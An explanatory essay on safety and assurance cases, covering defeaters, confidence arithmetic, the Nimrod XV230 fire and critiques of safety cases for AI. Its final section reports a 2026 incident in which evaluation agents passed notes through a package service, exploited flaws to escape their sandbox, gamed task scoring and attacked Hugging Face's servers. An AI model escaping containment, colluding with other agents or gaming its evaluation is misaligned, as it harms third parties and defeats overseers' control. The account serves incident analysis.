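The people who wrote the hospital's case want it to succeed, so they are badly placed to find its faults. The pharmacist who designed the exercise with planted errors, for example, is unlikely to look hard for reasons why it proves nothing. Safety engineers therefore ask other people to challenge the case by writing defeaters, which are doubts like the two listed in the cyber template.

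*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if accepted, doesn't support the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give a wartime example that fits the undercutting type. The US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to put extra armour on its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. Abraham Wald noticed that the counts, though accurate, covered only planes that had come back. Most planes hit badly in the engines had not, so the engines needed the armour.

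### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby introduced a method built around such doubts in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), and explained how to judge the result in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024). The author first builds the positive argument. Anyone may then attach a doubt to any part of it, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Until somebody deals with the doubt, the claim it touches and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported, but not as false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

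The team can refute the doubt with its own argument and evidence. If the doubt is justified, the team has to change the argument or the system, unless the flaw is small enough to accept openly as a residual doubt. It keeps refuted doubts in the file so that a later assessor with the same worry can find the answer.

A team can stop challenging its argument only when it has considered all credible doubts so thoroughly that none remains that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a case indefeasible. But a team may run out of doubts because it was thorough or because it lacked imagination, and the method provides no way to tell which. For frontier AI, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends bringing in challengers from outside the developer whose explicit job is to find flaws.

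### Three doubts about the discharge letters

Leaving the dose-checking program aside, the hospital's larger trial gave a cautious estimate of 0.92 serious errors per 10,000 letters, just under the limit of one. Suppose the medical director now invites objections.

A junior doctor doubts that the reviewers would have recognised a serious error, which undermines the evidence for the claim about drafts. The pharmacist slips 100 errors into drafts the reviewers are reading, and they find all 100. Allowing a 2.5% chance of being wrong, as before, she can say that they recognise at least 96% of serious errors. The estimate rises to 0.96, which is still just under the limit, so the doubt is refuted.

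The sister on the geriatric ward accepts both sets of results but doubts that they can be multiplied together, because the long letters that the tool handles badly may also be the ones where clinicians miss most errors. The pharmacist finds that 100 of her 200 planted errors were in long letters, and that clinicians missed 15 of those but only five of the others. If the tool made all its errors in long letters, the cautious estimate would be 1.5 in 10,000. The sister is right, so the hospital has to change something. It could leave long letters to the doctors, but those take the most time to write. It could instead have a second pharmacist read them after the clinician. If one letter in ten is long, she would read 2,000 a year, which would take about 333 hours at ten minutes each. If she caught half of the remaining errors, the estimate would fall to 0.75 in 10,000, but the hospital would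 need evidence that she does.

The IT department raises the last objection. When the records system fails, the tool reads a backup that may be an hour old, so it could miss a late change of dose. IT expects this to affect about five letters a year. If one in 20 of those patients had a late change, and clinicians missed one such error in five, a serious error would get through about once in 20 years. The director accepts this as a residual doubt and signs her name next to it.

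Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only if the team has considered how likely it is to be wrong about the doubt and what the worst consequence would be. They also distinguish doubts that never matter, however many there are, from minor ones that could add up. The backup problem is one of the minor ones. The claim allows two serious errors a year in 20,000 letters and the estimate is already 1.5, so ten doubts of this size would use up the remaining 0.5.

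### Recording a doubt so that others can use it

A year later, someone else may have to decide whether the backup problem still matters, and a note reading "IT worried about old data" won't help much. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-page form for recording doubts, based on 16 requirements drawn from 46 papers. The form records what the doubt attacks, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it arises, and how people are dealing with it. It also records the assumptions behind the doubt, the remaining risk, and the event that should prompt a review.

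One example concerns a drone that must detect other aircraft beyond its pilot's sight. The safety argument assumed that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. A card recording a doubt about this assumption notes that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify errors they have in common. It also records that this appeared in 15 of 100 test missions, that the remedy isn't available on every model of drone, and that some risk of missing an aircraft remains.

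The researchers found that several published defeaters were little more than "Unless it doesn't work". The form makes such entries harder to write, but they admit it can't prevent what they call defeater hacking, in which a team records easy doubts and leaves out the awkward ones. They have tried the cards on two cases but not yet studied how other people use them.

### How much a piece of evidence adds

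People can also end up confident in a claim without the evidence having contributed much. Suppose the director was 90% sure of the tool before the trial because she likes the supplier, and is 90% sure afterwards. Her final confidence looks respectable, but the trial did nothing to justify it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare confidence in a claim C before and after seeing the evidence E, using a measure they credit to Keynes:

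support = log [P(C given E) / P(C)]

If evidence raises an assessor's confidence from 50% to 90%, the ratio is 1.8 and its base-10 logarithm is 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". The director's trial scores zero on this measure.

Allied codebreakers in the Second World War used another version, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This ratio divides the probability of the result if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, so assessors have to consider how easily a bad system could have produced the same result.

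Both measures favour evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. After 6,000 clean drafts, another 1,000 from the same reviewers would surprise nobody. The exercise with planted errors could have gone badly even if all those drafts were perfect, so it was a better use of the pharmacist's time.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose a claim depends on five sub-claims, all of which must be true, and the director is 95% confident in each. She might expect to be about 95% confident in the whole. But each sub-claim has a 5% chance of being false, and in the worst case these chances never overlap, so the chance that at least one is false is 25%. Her figures guarantee only 75% confidence in the whole:

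confidence in the whole ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts)

If five sub-claims are independent and each is held with 95% confidence, the confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It could be as high as 95%, but only if the sub-claims were either all true or all false. The hospital's main claim depends on six such claims, so 95% confidence in each would guarantee only 70% confidence that all six are true.

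For illustration, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* filled in a branch of the cyber template where Feakins and colleagues found no argument between claim and evidence. It added a claim that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This requires detection within a day, a revised safety case within five days and shutdown within one more. The estimated confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to 22%. One recorded defeater was that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure, even though it had worked in tests. Writing the argument out made its weakness obvious. High overall confidence is harder to reach in larger cases. For a fragment with seven components, the researchers found that 95% confidence overall needed 99.3% in each.

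Adding up doubts is only right when every sub-claim is necessary. In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their 2024 paper saying that they no longer recommended their two simple formulas, the sum of doubts and the plain product, for general use. Both formulas ignore the reasons why an argument has several parts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, choose the calculation according to how the sub-claims relate. For three sub-claims held at 90%, 85% and 80%, they get very different answers:

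| How the sub-claims support the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nobody knows how the doubts overlap | At least 55% |
| All are necessary, and they are independent | 61% |
| They cover separate parts of the risk: 50%, 30% and 20% of it | 86.5% |
| Each is an independent line of support for the whole claim | 99.7% |

### Two legs that stand on the same ground

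Regulators like separate lines of support for the reason given in the last row of the table. Where a nuclear plant's safety depends on software, the British regulator ONR expects a justification in two parts, often called legs. One leg is the quality of the maker's process, from the specification to the finished system. The other is checking of the finished product by people who did not build it, preferably with different methods. Good work in one leg is meant to compensate for hidden faults in the other.

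Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the arithmetic with a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence and an analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

Suppose that both legs assume the specification is correct, and there is a 3% chance that it is wrong. In that case, the maker would have carefully followed the wrong specification, and the independent team would have checked the product against the same document. The 5% and 10% doubts therefore both include the same 3 percentage points. Combining the legs reduces only the rest, so the total doubt is about 3.1%, six times the figure for independent legs. Improving either leg could not bring it below 3%.

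Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by multiplying the combined figure by their confidence that the legs are independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result drops from 99.5% to 89.5%. This is a useful warning but too low as an estimate, because testing alone gives 95% and adding a second leg can't reduce the confidence that the first one provides.

The hospital could easily make this mistake. If it added the supplier's own test results to its 6,000 drafts, its argument would seem to have two legs. But if both sets of reviewers had used a definition of serious error that didn't cover leaving out a fall on the ward, neither would have counted a letter that did so. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a similar warning about AI systems that use a second, separately developed system as a backup. The backup probably makes the whole much safer, but it is very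 hard to show by how much, because nobody can simply assume that the two fail independently.

### Whether to put a number on confidence

Many specialists think that assessors should not calculate an overall confidence figure. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published tests of 12 proposed methods for doing so. They altered the inventors' own examples and found that every method could give implausible answers. In one example, the safety of a system depended on a complete list of hazards. When they cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. They concluded that such methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

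Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0, people check whether an argument is sound before calculating anything, and would have rejected one whose list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete. Their new method would also have given a sensible answer, 0.009%. The reply deals with the known counterexamples, but it doesn't show that the method's figures match how often real claims turn out to be true. Bloomfield and Rushby say their earlier figures meant little in absolute terms and were for comparing arguments.

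*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively. Its own researchers found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought the attempt improved the case. They also proposed having a panel of language models estimate the probabilities so that outsiders could repeat the process.

Both words and numbers can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They also mention the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical estimates of risk that didn't reflect engineers' serious concerns. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes reporting how many recorded doubts the team has resolved, such as nine out of ten, instead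 of a probability. But that figure doesn't show how serious the remaining doubt is, and a team can improve it by inventing trivial doubts and resolving them.

A number is most useful to the hospital in the claim itself, because "fewer than one in 10,000" can turn out to be false. Putting figures on the director's confidence in the case mainly helps her find its weakest part. If she is 95% sure of most of the sub-claims but only 60% sure that serious errors have no other route to family doctors, she knows what to investigate next. She shouldn't multiply these figures together and put the result on the front page as her confidence in the whole case.

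### Language models as reviewers

Challenging a large case takes a lot of skilled time. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, put the rules into prompts, and asked four language models to review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. Most of the models reviewed fairly well, with DeepSeek-R1 ahead of GPT-4.1, but they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to help the author. The researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested models on the narrower task of suggesting defeaters, in two case studies.

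Those models are well out of date, and current ones would probably do better. Inventing a few false doubts also does fairly little harm, since a person can dismiss them in minutes. A model that finds nothing wrong is more dangerous if people treat that result as a second, independent line of argument. If the hospital had the supplier's model review the case for the supplier's letter tool, the model might overlook the same omissions as the tool.

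### What should reopen which claim

Even a case that survives every challenge describes the system as it was when the team finished. The hospital can decide in advance which changes make a claim unsupported again, much as the 2016 change to the 737 MAX's software should have reopened Boeing's assumption about pilots:

| What changes | What to reopen | What the hospital may be able to keep |
|---|---|---|
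| The supplier updates the model | Error rate in drafts; whether the test drafts match; which letters go wrong | The clinicians' catch rate, if the new version makes similar mistakes |
| The children's ward wants the tool | Everything, since this is a new main claim | The contract that requires notice of updates |
| The tool gains the power to send letters itself | Whether errors have another route to family doctors | The tests of drafts, if drafting is unchanged |
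| The hospital cuts night staff | The clinicians' catch rate, especially in long letters | The tests of drafts |
| Serious errors in signed letters increase | The rate in normal running, then each claim beneath it | Nothing, until someone finds the cause |

The last row needs a threshold. At the permitted rate of two serious errors a year, two would fall in the same month only about once every 80 months, so two in a month is a reasonable signal to go back to the template. But family doctors won't notice or report every error, and by the time they do, patients may already have been harmed. The errors that clinicians catch in drafts give an earlier warning. On the hospital's figures, clinicians should find at most about one a month, so four in the week after an update would be alarming even if none got past them.

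Several groups want to build such triggers into the way organisations run AI systems. *AssuranceOps*, by DNV, a company that publishes its own recommended practice on the subject, proposes connecting the assurance case to the software that trains, releases and monitors a model. Staff would then revisit the affected claims when the system changes, a problem appears or new evidence arrives. One of DNV's examples is an autonomous ship that must navigate safely when visibility drops. The claim that it can do so depends on how well a vision model copes with fog, so staff would revisit it if the model were updated or a camera became worn. DNV argues that without this connection, teams update their cases by hand and only occasionally, so the cases stop matching the systems.

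Bloomfield and Rushby also want cases to be updated more often, and took part in a US military research programme on automating certification. Its tools stored documents as data so that new test results could feed into a case. They say some of these tools are still at an early stage. Gohar and colleagues point out that somebody has to specify any automatic trigger beforehand. If a new medicine came into use with a name very like an old one, the hospital's AI tool might start to confuse the two even though nothing in the hospital's software had changed. The hospital therefore still needs periodic reviews by people who work on the wards.

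Automation can show that a claim needs new evidence, but people still have to collect it. If the supplier updated the model every two months and the hospital repeated its 1,000 hours of reading each time, the reading would take 6,000 hours a year. A tool that saved ten minutes on each of 20,000 letters would save only about 3,300 hours. A contract that fixed the version for a year would therefore be worth having even if it meant using an older model, as long as the hospital tested the replacement before the year was up.

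## How assurance cases themselves become paperwork

Challenging an assurance case and keeping it current take so much work that an organisation may be tempted to do neither and simply keep the document. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. Engineers and officials spent about four years on it, and Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* gives its cost as £400,000. Within about two years of the case's completion, a Nimrod caught fire in flight because of a danger the case should have revealed.

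### The fire on XV230

All 14 people on board the Nimrod XV230 died on 2 September 2006, when it caught fire and exploded on its way to a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes after the aircraft refuelled from a tanker, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay, and smoke entered the cabin. They turned towards Kandahar but had no way to reach the fire. They sent their last radio message five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards the pilot of another aircraft reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

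The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to look into the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) about 20 months later. According to its summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling, collected in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, and caught fire on a duct that carried very hot air. Designers had created this danger in three steps, fitting the duct in about 1969, connecting an extra cooling unit to it in about 1979, and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

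The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, adds that there is at least an even chance that no part of the aircraft failed. The valve released the fuel as designed, and the duct was at its intended temperature. An analysis that considered only broken parts would have missed the hazard.

### How the fatal hazard got through

Regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. The Nimrod's safety case was prepared between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, the Ministry of Defence's project team did the third, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they saw the job as filling in forms.

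The Nimrod's thirty years of flying are evidence, but the aircraft was used differently for much of that time. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when the work began, and the RAF had been flying the fleet much harder since the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The RAF had also lost other Nimrods, though to unrelated causes such as bird strikes.

The assumption seems to have discouraged people from checking even simple facts about the bay:

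| What the safety case contained | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | It had neither |
| The hot duct ran only while the engines were starting | It ran routinely in flight to supply the extra cooling unit |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some parts |
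| Fuel leaks from pipes were "improbable", with one leak from a coupling per million flying hours | By 2006 the operational aircraft had a coupling leak about once a fortnight |
| Nothing about the overflow valve just in front of the bay | Earlier flights had shown that fuel from it could run back along the fuselage and get inside through joints |

The estimated leak rate was far too low. One leak a fortnight is 26 a year, and at one per million flying hours it would take about 3,000 aircraft flying nonstop to produce that many. The engineers may have meant the figure for a single coupling, but even with 500 couplings per aircraft, six Nimrods would have had to fly nonstop all year to produce 26 leaks.

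BAE Systems had numbered the danger from the duct H73 but had not properly assessed it. It left 40% of all the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, its representatives implied that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

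The project team then had to settle the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader told the inquest that an explosion in the bay was graded "improbable", and that a higher grade would have required further action. In November 2004 a duct connected to the extra cooling unit had burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have alerted everyone.

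A manufacturer, a customer and an independent adviser had each nominally examined the aircraft, but all three started from the belief that it was safe, so the second and third examinations added almost nothing to the first. Anyone who read the reports would have seen that many hazards were unresolved and that the conclusion did not follow. Defenders of safety cases can fairly say that the method had exposed these problems and that people failed by not reading the reports. A critic can answer that this is to be expected when a method produces so much paper.

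Financial pressure also played a part. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, describes a target to cut the output costs of the ministry's logistics organisation by 20% between 2000 and 2006. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 people had to be on top of their budgets to get ahead, whereas earlier it had been airworthiness.

### Twelve faults and a proposed cure

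Haddon-Cave found similar faults in a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases, and he listed twelve:

| Where the fault lies | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The document | It is too long, its language is obscure, it treats trivial hazards like catastrophic ones, and it costs more than the risks justify |
| The authors | They are outside consultants, some of whom have never seen the aircraft, and they get too little help from the people who fly and repair it |
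| The content | The authors dig through old design papers, ignore wear and age, write only to comply with a rule, and argue that the aircraft is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe |
| After approval | Auditors check the process and not the substance, and nobody uses the document |

Consultants sometimes made reports longer to justify their invoices and give the reports what Haddon-Cave called a "thud factor". The Nimrod's safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. Operators at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, did not know the safety case existed, though a mechanic there could have corrected its entry about the fire suppression system by looking in the bay.

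Few of these complaints were new. Lord Cullen, who had recommended safety cases for oil platforms, heard similar ones at his later inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. One railway inspector told him that hiring consultants to write the cases was "completely ineffective". In 2008 Tim Kelly of the University of York, a leading developer of Goal Structuring Notation, had warned that complicated diagrams make people overconfident. He described a diagram in which the only support for the claim that all identified hazards are acceptably mitigated is a link to the hazard log. On the Nimrod, that link would have led to a log in which two in five hazards were still open. Haddon-Cave also mentions diagrams that were yards long.

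He proposed that the services and their regulator write the cases themselves, with a major role for crews and maintainers. Each type of aircraft would have one case for its whole life, backed by one risk register. The cases would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite", and would be called "risk cases" to remind everyone that their purpose was to manage risk. He also agreed with Kelly and his colleague John McDermid that a case should argue that the risks are under control, and identify where they are not, instead of arguing that the system is safe.

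The government responded in December 2009. According to slides by the Military Aviation Authority (2014), it accepted 62 of the 84 recommendations in full and 18 in principle. It rejected the other four, which concerned the new name for the cases, who should authorise aircraft for service, the title of a senior post, and a professional body for safety experts. The refusal to rename the cases mattered little in itself, and the ministry used the phrase "platform risk cases" in its reply to another recommendation. The government departed further from Haddon-Cave's proposals by not letting the regulator own the cases. The regulator assesses and audits them instead. This was probably wise, since a regulator that owned a case would be badly placed to criticise it.

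External auditors then checked the reforms one by one. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* (MAA External Audit Panel, 2012) marks most of the items on safety cases and risk registers as complete. One of them is a common four-by-four risk matrix, which will have the usual faults of such grids. The MAA External Audit Panel (2017) notes that its 2014 predecessor was satisfied that the ministry had implemented the recommendations as intended.

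Yet according to the regulator's own manual, safety cases were "all too often" well-intentioned stores of evidence with nothing to connect it to the safety claim. A study commissioned by the regulator recommended in October 2016 that cases be built around an argument. So seven years after the review, with a new regulator and new rules, many teams were still collecting documents without making that argument. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) evidently thinks its own industry could do the same, because its guide for inspectors has an appendix on the Nimrod's shortcomings.

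### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases have a more basic problem than their length or who writes them. Her main worry in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), a critique that safety engineers still argue about, is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. If a manager asks engineers to argue that a system is safe, they will look for reasons why it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems she identifies closely match those Haddon-Cave found. The Nimrod fits her account well, since every factual error in the table made the aircraft look safer than it was.

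In testimony reproduced in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she also described a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

She proposes instead that engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, early enough to change the design. She developed a hazard analysis method for this, called STPA. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then look at each action that a person or a computer takes to control the system. They ask how the action could lead to a loss if it happened at the wrong time, went on too long, or didn't happen at all. In the hospital, signing a letter is one such action. A doctor might sign before the last blood test comes back, and counting errors in drafts would not reveal this.

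In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety specialists, one engineer was willing to believe that a regulator who relies on safety cases is more likely to accept a dangerous system as safe than one who requires specific protective measures and ticks them off. She did not think confirmation bias, in the term's original sense, was the reason. On the same list, Squair (2014), in *NYTimes*, said he would have more faith in a safety case if its authors turned it into an argument that the system is unsafe.

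Supporters of safety cases take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it credible, though they argue that some other criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

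Her alternative doesn't remove the bias, though. Boeing carried out a hazard analysis of the 737 MAX's software, and it left in place a convenient assumption about how quickly pilots would react. Ticking off required measures, like following the old power press rules, guards only against dangers that somebody foresaw. But the question people start with does seem to affect what they find. An engineer who asks why the bay is safe may be content with an entry about fire suppression, while one who asks how a fire could start there has to find out where the fuel and the heat come from. Recording defeaters makes the second question part of the safety case, provided the people who write them want to find problems.

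Even people who want to be fair can reason badly. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues published a catalogue of fallacies for people who write or review safety arguments, drawn partly from flaws in real ones. One is the argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Another is the omission of key evidence, such as earlier sightings of fuel running back along Nimrods. They surveyed too few real arguments to show how common such mistakes are, but they did find them in arguments prepared for serious purposes.

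### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nobody has shown that safety cases either reduce accidents or increase them. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases had "experienced much higher accident rates", and gave offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a bold statement. The comparison is weak because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, and because governments tend to demand safety cases from industries that have just had a disaster, as Britain did after Piper Alpha. The Deepwater Horizon, however, was working in American waters, where the law did not require a safety case.

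Comparing an industry before and after it adopts safety cases is also difficult. Suppose an industry has a major accident once every ten years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of seeing at most one accident over the next 30 years would be about 56%, compared with 20% if the cases had no effect. That result would therefore be less than three times as likely if safety cases halved the rate as if they did nothing. Better equipment, training and inspection over the same period could also explain it.

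Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that the same question remains unanswered for most other safety activities. This is a fair reply to anyone who singles out safety cases, but it gives a hospital no reason to pay for one. Even expert opinion is thinly documented. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that little was known about what safety experts thought of the benefits and difficulties of assurance cases.

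Haddon-Cave concluded that if people had prepared the Nimrod's safety case with proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risk and the 14 people would not have died. He may well be right, since the duct, the valve and the missing insulation were all visible. But people working with that skill and care might have found the risk without a safety case. Researchers could get better evidence by counting something more frequent than disasters, such as how often work on a case leads engineers to change a design, as with the shutdown valves on the North Sea platform. That would at least show whether safety cases have any effect, although a design change isn't always an improvement.

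### The same dispute over AI

Critics of safety cases for AI have raised similar objections. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the approach has bad "epistemic effects", meaning it harms how people form their beliefs, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. If a company needs a convincing case before it can release a model, the employees who know the model best will have a reason to spend their time arguing that it is safe.

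Feakins and colleagues agree with much of this, but they think it applies to how AI researchers have used safety cases, not to safety cases themselves. Much of the published work on AI is about justifying the release of a model that already exists, in effect by arguing that the developer looked for problems and found none. That can easily become what safety engineers call "paper safety", where the case merely confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues say that in their own field, people should gather evidence about risks throughout development and use it to make decisions. An AI developer might change the training data or methods to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. Managers might also weigh the risks of a new design before building it, such as one that performs better but whose reasoning people can't follow.

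Feakins and colleagues make the same complaint about Bowen and colleagues, who took a 1997 British military standard to mean that a developer can stop testing after confirming one compelling case. They call this reading questionable because the Ministry of Defence keeps reassessing its equipment until it goes out of service.

Feakins and colleagues are right that timing matters. The Nimrod's engineers wrote their case more than 30 years after the first aircraft entered service, when any serious discovery meant modifying or grounding an old fleet that the RAF needed. An early discovery is easier to act on, so people have less reason to avoid making one. But a developer that begins its case on the first day of training still wants to release the model, which is the motive that worries Greenblatt. Feakins and colleagues also compare what AI developers do with what other industries are supposed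 to do, and the regulator's findings on military aircraft suggest that those industries often fall short as well.

Greenblatt's preference for collecting evidence also has a weakness. The regulator repeatedly found evidence in military safety cases that nobody had connected to a claim. Much depends on whether a company in a hurry is more likely to argue too eagerly or to gather results without asking what they mean, and some companies may do both.

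In an influential paper on AI safety cases, Clymer and colleagues suggested dealing with the motive directly by having reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case, so that somebody argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases. This objection seems weak, because the ministry rejected a new name for a document, which has no bearing on whether a second team should argue the other side. A second team would cost more and would need access to the model and some protection from the people who want to release it.

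### Telling a working case from a decorative one

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable", if people use them properly. The medical director can find out whether hers is more than paperwork by asking what has changed because of it. The hospital's case led staff to plan a second check of long letters after the ward sister raised her doubt. If writing it had changed nothing about the tool, the wards or the contract, the case would probably have just described a decision the hospital had already taken.

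The director can also check what happens to unfinished items. On the Nimrod, an open hazard had no consequences because the project team could close it by choosing a category. The hospital could decide beforehand to keep the tool off a ward while any claim about serious errors lacks support, and to bar anyone who needs the tool to succeed from waiving this rule. If the catch rate were still unknown on the planned starting date, the director would face an awkward choice, but she would make it knowingly.

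Checking a random sample of facts takes little work. If one in ten of the factual statements in the case were false, a check of 20 would find at least one false statement about 88% of the time. The checker has to go to the wards and look, because comparing the case with other documents would only show that the facts had been copied accurately. BAE Systems' statements about the duct might have passed a check against the original drawings, because crews only began using the duct throughout the flight after the change of about 1979.

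The director will probably be tempted to let the supplier or a consultant write the case. Either could help with the statistics, but neither knows what the wards are like at night. The case depends on clinicians catching at least 84% of serious errors, so she could ask a night-shift doctor whether that is realistic and what gets in the way. If the doctor has never heard of the case, the hospital has left out the people who work with the system, as the Nimrod's engineers did.

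## What AI developers and laws now ask for

The Nimrod's engineers relied on a fire suppression system that the aircraft did not have. OpenAI similarly relied on the isolation of the computers where it tested how well its AI models could break into other systems. In July 2026 the models got out and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

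The models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" in which agents could use the network only to install software through an internal service.

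OpenAI explained in August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that agents used that service to leave one another notes and then found previously unknown flaws in it that let them reach the internet. Between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems.

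METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI's offices with a third from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to find out why the agents had done it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work alone, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

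Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right strings without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they got the strings, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR's account is valuable because outsiders rarely get to study an incident like this, but OpenAI limited what METR could examine and publish. The researchers had six days on the premises. They could not examine the earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own computers, or the company's response, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the account. METR says that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid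 discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

The transcripts were so long that the researchers had AI models do much of the reading. METR's chief scientist called these models "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed them, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

### Whether anyone had stated and tested the premise

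The evaluation was safe only if an agent could not affect anything outside its test computer. OpenAI had some reason to believe this, since it says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. In its technical report, OpenAI adds that the controls balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time.

The sandbox's isolation depended on the models not finding an unknown flaw in the package service, and OpenAI was running the evaluation to learn how good they were at finding and exploiting flaws. An earlier test of the sandbox with weaker models, or with people, could not show that it would contain these models.

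The number of agents made the claim even harder to support by testing. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands. For a 95% chance that none of 20,000 agents would escape, each agent's chance of escaping would have to be below about 1 in 390,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take almost 1.2 million trials without an escape. The calculation also assumes that agents act independently, but these agents told one another what they had found. An argument from design, such as that the agents have no internet connection at all, is far easier to check.

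The premise had also failed before, and some of OpenAI's staff knew:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet and left notes for each other | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not understand what the notes meant |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service to communicate | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
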